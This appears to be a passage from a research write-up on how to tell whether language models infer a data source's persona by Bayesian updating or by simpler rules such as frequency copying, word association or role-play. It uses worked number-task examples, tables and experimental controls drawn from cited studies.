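The table matches each pattern with its likely causes and the test that would best separate them.

| Pattern | Candidate causes | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong persona spikes in one run, then collapses | Misleading early data, or overreaction | Repeat with many runs from the same source. If a given rival's odds rise tenfold in clearly more than a tenth of them, the model overreacts |
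| A wrong persona rises and falls in the average of many runs | A third hypothesis that loses to both personas, or uneven evidence | Plot the log odds for each pair of hypotheses. Steady lines fit Bayesian updating |
| The true persona falls in the average of many runs | Wrong likelihoods, or updating that breaks Bayes' rule | Ask the model what each persona would produce, and recalculate the posterior from its answers |
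| Belief changes after nearly neutral data | A new format or system message, or the act of training | Give neutral data in exactly the same format |
| The name fades while the behaviour grows | Forgetting, narrowed outputs, or an unnamed rival | Ask about the personas in the third person, use numbered options, and include the rival among them |
| Belief first moves against the evidence | The format counts as evidence, or sampling error | Vary format and content separately |
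| Belief swings without settling | Noise in the readout, or overreaction to each item | Repeat identical prompts to measure the noise, subtract it, and compare movement with the fall in uncertainty |
| One round of fine-tuning stands out | Sampling error, or a quirk of one training | Repeat the whole training with new random seeds |

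## Separating Bayesian updating from other explanations

A model that repeats earlier numbers can look as if it had inferred a persona. Agreement with Bayes' rule is much better evidence of Bayesian updating when other explanations predict different results for the same data.

### Copying observed frequencies

In the original version of the number task, persona A picks from 1 to 6 and persona B from 1 to 4. A *frequency copier* ignores the personas. It counts how often each number has appeared, adds one to each of the six counts so that no number becomes impossible, and predicts in proportion to the totals. If number $i$ has appeared $n_i$ times in $N$ draws, then

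$$P(x_{\text{next}} = i) = \frac{n_i + 1}{N + 6}$$

The table compares the copier with persona inference from even odds:

| Numbers seen | Chance of a 5 or 6 next, persona inference | Chance of a 5 or 6 next, copier | Chance of a 6 next, persona inference | Chance of a 6 next, copier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 33.3% | 8.3% | 16.7% |
| 5 low | 3.9% | 18.2% | 1.9% | 9.1% |
| 10 low | 0.6% | 12.5% | 0.3% | 6.3% |
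| 10 low and one 5 | 33.3% | 17.6% | 16.7% | 5.9% |

The most useful case is the 5 after ten low numbers. Under persona inference, the 5 raises the chance of a 6 from 0.3 to 16.7 percent, because only A could have produced it and A also produces 6s. The copier's chance of a 6 falls slightly, because the 5 is one more number that isn't a 6. A readout that pulls every answer towards the middle could distort the percentages, but it wouldn't reverse the direction of the change.

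The experimenter can also keep the same ten low numbers and change the dice described in the prompt. If the candidates are now a six-sided die and an eight-sided die, the chance of a 5 or 6 should be 33 percent instead of 0.6 percent, because low numbers now favor the six-sided die. A copier that adds one to each count would only fall from 12.5 to 11 percent, since it now has eight counts instead of six.

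The softened version is a poor choice for separating persona inference from copying. After ten low numbers, persona inference puts the probability of a 5 or 6 at 11.1 percent, which is hard to distinguish from the copier's 12.5 percent.

Real models do copy outputs from their examples. In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, Ozelim and Zenil (2026) listed all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions in a tiny programming language. They gave shorter programs a higher prior and calculated the exact posterior for a hidden program's next output. Across 105 model runs, the best models answered up to 92 percent of questions correctly. But 41 percent of the wrong answers exactly repeated an output from the examples, and the share rose to 70 percent by eight examples.

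When the models predicted an output one symbol at a time, they were about as far from the exact posterior as simple counters of earlier symbols were. This is weaker evidence of copying, because two predictors can be equally far from a target without resembling each other. It is also weaker because most of the distance came from predicting where the output would end, and the exact posterior itself fitted the chosen tasks badly on that prediction.

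### What a failed test rejects

The frequency copier's formula matches exact Bayesian updating under one particular prior. Suppose someone thinks the source is a loaded die and considers every possible set of six probabilities equally likely. After the data, the density of each set $p_1, \dots, p_6$ is proportional to $p_1^{n_1} \cdots p_6^{n_6}$, and the average of $p_i$ under that density is $(n_i+1)/(N+6)$, which is the copier's formula. So a model that gives a 5 or 6 a combined 12.5 percent chance after ten low numbers may be updating perfectly from that prior.

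Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found both kinds of Bayesian predictor in small transformers. They trained the networks on sequences of balls drawn from a fixed set of urns, each with its own mix of ball types. Some networks predicted as if the source had to be one of the training urns, which is like persona inference with urns in place of personas. Others predicted from the observed frequencies plus a small constant, as if any urn were possible. Networks trained on more urns tended to use this frequency rule. With an intermediate number of urns, networks began close to the frequency rule, and their predictions moved towards those that assume a training urn as training went on.

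A failed test therefore shows that at least one of the updating rule, the prior and the set of hypotheses is wrong, but not which. Ozelim and Zenil make this point about their own results. Their prompt mentioned a fixed program but not the programming language or the preference for short programs, so a model's distance from the exact posterior reflects both how it updates and how it interprets "a program". They propose repeating the test with the full rules in the prompt, and again with an account of how they selected the tasks. The number task could use the same three kinds of prompt.

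Another useful check is to calculate what prior would make the model's answer consistent with Bayesian updating. Suppose the ten low numbers are three 1s, three 2s, two 3s and two 4s. Personas A and B together, weighted equally, make this sequence about 37 times as probable as the loaded die does. To give a 5 or 6 a 12 percent chance after seeing it, a Bayesian would have to start at about 840 to 1 in favour of the loaded die. Such a prior is hard to believe of a model that can correctly repeat the prompt's description of the two personas.

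Ozelim and Zenil do something similar for programs. If a Bayesian's hypotheses are deterministic, its total surprise at the true outputs can't exceed the negative logarithm of its prior for the true program. In 86.7 percent of 23,998 sequences, the models' total surprise was over 10 bits, so a Bayesian would need a prior below 1 in 1,024 for the true program to match them. With millions of possible programs, such a prior is reasonable, and the sequences were too short to rule it out.

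A better test is one that a Bayesian reasoner should pass whatever its prior. With a hidden program and no noise, each new example can only eliminate programs, so the probability of the true one cannot fall. The models lost a correct answer after a further example 6,545 times and gained one 13,702 times. A Bayesian's top answer can also change from right to wrong while a wrong hypothesis survives, but the exact posterior lost a correct answer only once for every nine times it gained one, and it always recovered. Measuring the probability of the true answer, instead of whether it ranked first, would test the updating directly.

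### Association between words

In the chatbot experiments, GPT-4o saw German replies and then called itself Pangolin. Imran and colleagues propose two possible mechanisms. In *latent multi-hop reasoning*, the model first infers a description from the replies ("this chatbot answers in German") and then works out which name matches it. In *associative activation*, fine-tuning has stored the name and its description close together in the model's internal representations. German text activates the description, which activates the name, without any judgement about who wrote the text.

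Pure association and stepwise inference both predict that the model will name Pangolin more often after German replies, so the original result can't separate them. Imran and colleagues suggest asking which chatbot would *not* have produced the replies, or whether the model is named after an amphibian. Under pure association, "Pangolin" should be the likeliest answer to the first question because it is the most active name, while under stepwise inference the model should avoid it. The second question requires a further step from the name to the animal.

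A model might fail these questions for other reasons. Imran and colleagues cite evidence that language models have trouble chaining facts from their training data, so a model could infer Pangolin and still fail to conclude "not an amphibian". A control would put the name in the prompt and ask the same questions. If the model then answers correctly, its earlier failure probably came from the inference about the name.

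Numbers allow a sharper test, because the experimenter can make association favour one persona and the evidence favour the other. Suppose the prompt describes 4 as Marrel's favourite number, which he picks 30 percent of the time, with the other five at 14 percent each. Tovin likes 2 and 4 equally and picks each 40 percent of the time, with the other four at 5 percent each. The word "favourite" links 4 more closely to Marrel, but each 4 multiplies the odds for Tovin by 1.33. After five 4s in a row, Tovin's probability should rise from 0.50 to 0.81. The experimenter should also swap the names and vary the wording, in case "favourite" links 4 to Marrel only weakly.

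### Role-play

A commenter who tried to repeat the biographical-facts experiments of Berczi and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B often commented on the task. After 15 facts about the notorious historical figure, it wrote that the user seemed to be piecing together a person's profile. The commenter suspected that the model was following an implied instruction to play a part. Berczi and colleagues replied that they had seen the same behaviour and that prompted personas are largely role-play, while fine-tuned personas seem to go deeper.

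This rules out the idea that the model mistakes itself for the figure, at least in those conversations. The model could still be making an inference, because it can't play the right character until it has worked out who the character is. Wu takes a similar distinction from the philosopher David Hume, who held that a person can reason within a supposition without believing it.

Role-play makes the adoption curve harder to interpret. The rate at which a model answers as the figure is roughly the probability that it recognises the figure multiplied by the probability that it then plays along. A rate of 50 percent could mean that the model always recognises the figure and plays along half the time, or that it recognises the figure half the time and then always plays along. Only the probability of recognising the figure is relevant to how well the model infers the persona from the facts.

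To separate inferring a persona from adopting it, the experimenter can ask both "Who do these facts describe?" and "Who are you?" If the model gives the right name after three facts for the first question but only after eight for the second, the later crossover measures how readily the model adopts the persona. Telling the model not to adopt a character should then lower the curve for the second question and leave the first unchanged. The number task mostly avoids this problem by asking who wrote the numbers, so the model can name Tovin without pretending to be him.

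### Written calculation and familiar puzzles

If a model gets the right answer only by recognising a textbook exercise and working through Bayes' rule in writing, it should do much worse without written reasoning, or when the task doesn't look like a probability puzzle.

To disguise the test, the experimenter could replace the six numbers with six dishes and the two personas with two regular customers at a café. One customer orders all six dishes equally often, and the other orders only four of them. The prompt is a log of orders without the word "probability", and the model predicts the next order. The likelihood ratios stay the same, so a Bayesian's answers should too.

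The experimenter can then run the plain and disguised tasks, each with reasoning on and off. If the model stays close to the exact posterior on the disguised task without reasoning, a written calculation can't be the cause. If it does so only on the plain task with reasoning, a written calculation is the more likely explanation.

Researchers can also change the problem so that the textbook answer is wrong. Suppose the prompt explains that a referee crossed out every 5 and 6 before copying out the first ten remaining numbers. Both dice then produce each number from 1 to 4 with probability 1/4, so the list is no evidence for either persona and the posterior for B should stay at 0.50. A model that only recognises the puzzle would give the usual 0.98.

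Disguising a problem can also hide the evidence from the model. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) tested whether small transformers could judge if a function on 16 symbols followed a rule or was an arbitrary one-to-one mapping. One rule added the same amount to every input, wrapping round at 16. With ordinary integers, the networks' probability for this rule was off by 0.04 on average. With symbols whose meanings changed in every sequence, the error rose to 0.92, even though each sequence began with a key giving the symbols' order. Networks up to 112 times larger still failed.

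The disguise made no difference to a second rule, in which the function pairs up symbols, so that if 3 leads to 9, then 9 leads to 3. Checking this rule requires only matching symbols, whereas the first rule requires arithmetic. The first rule also became easy again when the symbols kept the same meanings throughout training. The café version should therefore be a fair disguise, since the model needs to know only which dishes each customer orders. A persona who prefers even numbers would be a bad choice, because a dish's name doesn't show whether the number it replaces is even.

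Written reasoning doesn't always help. Dalal and colleagues gave examples of the pairing rule to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all now old, and asked for step-by-step reasoning. The models answered correctly 6 to 9 percent of the time, about the same as chance. Judged by its next-token probabilities, GPT-4o was right 21 percent of the time, and it gave the right answer a probability of 98.7 percent where the evidence for pairing was strong. GPT-4o wrote no reasoning in this second test, so a written calculation can't explain the result.

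Word association could also explain why a model that has read "f(3) = 9" answers 3 to "f(9) =", since the two numbers appeared together. To test this, the experimenter could first break the pairing rule (if f(a) = b, then f(b) = a) with f(3) = 9 and f(9) = 7, then give f(5) = 12 and ask for f(12). Association would still favour 5, but a Bayesian who has ruled out pairing would give 5 only a 1 in 13 chance, the same as every other unused number.

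### Fitting the rivals to the same answers

A real model's behavior may not match any of these explanations exactly, and it may reflect a combination of several. The experimenter can write each explanation as a formula that predicts the model's probabilities, estimate its free parameters from some of the data, and compare the formulas on the rest. As with the S-curve in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, a close fit by one formula is not enough to show that its explanation is correct.

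A free parameter can make the wrong formula look right. Suppose a model infers personas perfectly, so that after five low numbers it gives a 5 or 6 a 3.9 percent chance. A copier that adds one to each count predicts 18.2 percent, but a copier that adds 0.11 predicts 3.9 percent too. If the experimenter fits only sequences of five low numbers, the two explanations tie. They separate on data left out of the fit:

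| Numbers seen | Prediction | Persona inference | Copier that adds 0.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 low (used in the fit) | 5 or 6 next | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| None | 5 or 6 next | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| 10 low | 5 or 6 next | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| 10 low and one 5 | 6 next | 16.7% | 0.9% |

The held-out data should therefore include new kinds of sequence, different lengths and different pairs of personas. Holding out a random tenth of the readings is a much weaker test, because readings from the same run share most of their numbers, so the formula has in effect already been fitted to the held-out ones. The formulas should also be similarly flexible. If the copier has an adjustable constant, persona inference could have an adjustable weight on the evidence, which would let it describe a conservative model. A discount on old evidence is worth adding to both.

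Scoring the rival explanations before testing a language model is a useful way to check whether the task can separate them. In one of Ozelim and Zenil's tasks, a predictor that ignored the program's input stayed within 0.12 bits of the exact posterior, so a model's closeness to the posterior on that task would be weak evidence of inference. On a different task, a predictor that used only output frequencies needed 17.2 extra bits after one example. The fitting procedure should also identify the right explanation each time when given simulated answers from a known copier and a known persona-inferrer.

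Wurgaft and colleagues place a network on a scale between two rivals. Let $d_C$ be its distance from the frequency copier, $d_I$ its distance from the predictor that infers a familiar source, and $D$ the distance between the two:

$$\text{position} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{d_C - d_I}{D}\right)$$

The position is 0 for a pure copier and 1 for pure inference. Suppose a language model assigns a 7 percent chance to a 5 or 6 after five low numbers. Measuring distance in percentage points, $d_C$ is 11.2, $d_I$ is 3.1 and $D$ is 14.3, so the position is 0.78. A predictor far from both rivals could also score near the middle, so the separate distances matter too.

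They then modeled each network as an average of the two predictors, weighted by how well each fits the training data and how complex it is. With three free parameters and no access to the networks' internal weights, this model closely predicted the networks' outputs, including in training conditions left out of the fit. This is good evidence that the networks trained on urns blend the two predictors, which the researchers knew in advance. For a language model, the list of candidate predictors might not include the right one.

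For ordinary text, a regression can compare several simple explanations at once. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) predicts language models' log probabilities from the frequencies of single words and five-word sequences and from how similar a word's meaning is to its context. Each coefficient estimates the influence of one heuristic while holding the others constant. In the number task, the predictors could be the log probabilities from persona inference and from copying. The experimenter would need many sequences for which the two explanations make different predictions, such as ten low numbers and a 5, to separate their effects.

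### Bayesian wind tunnels

Another way to rule out rival explanations is to control everything the model is trained on. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on what they call *Bayesian wind tunnels*, which are tasks with known posteriors and far too many possible cases to memorise.

In one task, a random one-to-one mapping links 20 inputs to 20 outputs. The network receives some of the pairs and predicts the output for a new input. The correct prediction gives equal probability to every output that hasn't appeared. A transformer with 2.7 million parameters matched the uncertainty of the correct prediction to within 0.003 bits. A network of the same size without attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer look back at earlier tokens, was off by 1.85 bits.

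This result is less impressive than it sounds, because a rule such as "never repeat an output, and treat the rest equally" gives exactly the right answer. The network only has to eliminate possibilities, as it does when a 5 rules out persona B.

The second task requires graded belief. A hidden Markov model with five states produces a sequence of symbols, and the correct prediction depends on a running posterior over those states. The transformer's error was below 0.0001 bits at the training length of 20 symbols. It rose smoothly to 0.029 bits at 50 symbols, whereas a network that had memorised a 20-step procedure should have failed abruptly after the twentieth symbol. Renaming the hidden states made no difference.

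Dalal and colleagues' two-rule experiments come closer to persona inference, because the network must decide which kind of source produced the data. In one comparison, the pairing rule and an arbitrary one-to-one mapping start at even odds. Two ordinary examples raise the probability of pairing only to 0.55. If the third example reverses an earlier one, such as 9 leading back to 3, the probability jumps to 0.95, because an arbitrary mapping would produce that output only once in 14 times. The small transformer's implied probabilities were within 0.004 of the correct ones on average. It did even better when neither rule was a special case of the other, so a preference for the narrower hypothesis can't explain its success.

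These experiments show that ordinary next-token training can teach a transformer to do almost exact Bayesian updating, which removes one reason to doubt that language models could do the same. But each network trained only on the task it was tested on, where the Bayesian predictor has the lowest possible average penalty. A language model trains on a huge mixture of text in which sequences like these are rare, and it may have learned simpler rules that work well enough. Agarwal and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound and leave large pretrained models as an open question.

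The results for pretrained models are much less exact. On the pairing task, GPT-4o's implied probability for the rule was off by 0.18 on average and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 0.50. Dalal and colleagues warn that these figures are rough, since they had only the top five token probabilities for some models and 20 sampled answers for others. The prompt also never mentioned pairing or the even odds. A Bayesian who thought one mapping in a thousand was a pairing would give pairing a probability of 1.7 percent where the small transformer correctly gave about 95 percent. So some of the gap may come from a different prior rather than worse updating.

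*Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) looks for the same internal patterns in pretrained models with up to several billion parameters. The models read up to eight labelled words, such as "happy is positive", and then classified another. Their uncertainty differed from the calculated value by 0.23 to 0.59 bits on average, where one bit is complete uncertainty between two labels. In most of the models, internal activity moved along a single direction as the number of examples grew. But removing that direction from one small model, Pythia-410M, did no particular damage to its Bayesian-like behaviour, so the direction seems to reflect the model's uncertainty without being essential to the updating.

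One of the controls is also hard to interpret. Shuffling the labels among the words stopped the movement, and Agarwal and colleagues take this as a sign that the models respond to evidence. But the posterior in their formula depends only on the number of positive labels, which shuffling doesn't change, so a model that followed the formula should have moved just as before. The models may have been using the words' meanings, which would be sensible but isn't the inference in the formula.

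A small transformer trained on the number personas would still help check the experiment. The experimenter could compare its next-number predictions with the exact posterior predictive, then test it with the same name questions, multiple-choice probes and scoring used on the language model. If its predictions nearly matched the posterior predictive but those methods made it look conservative or forgetful, the error would come from the measurement.
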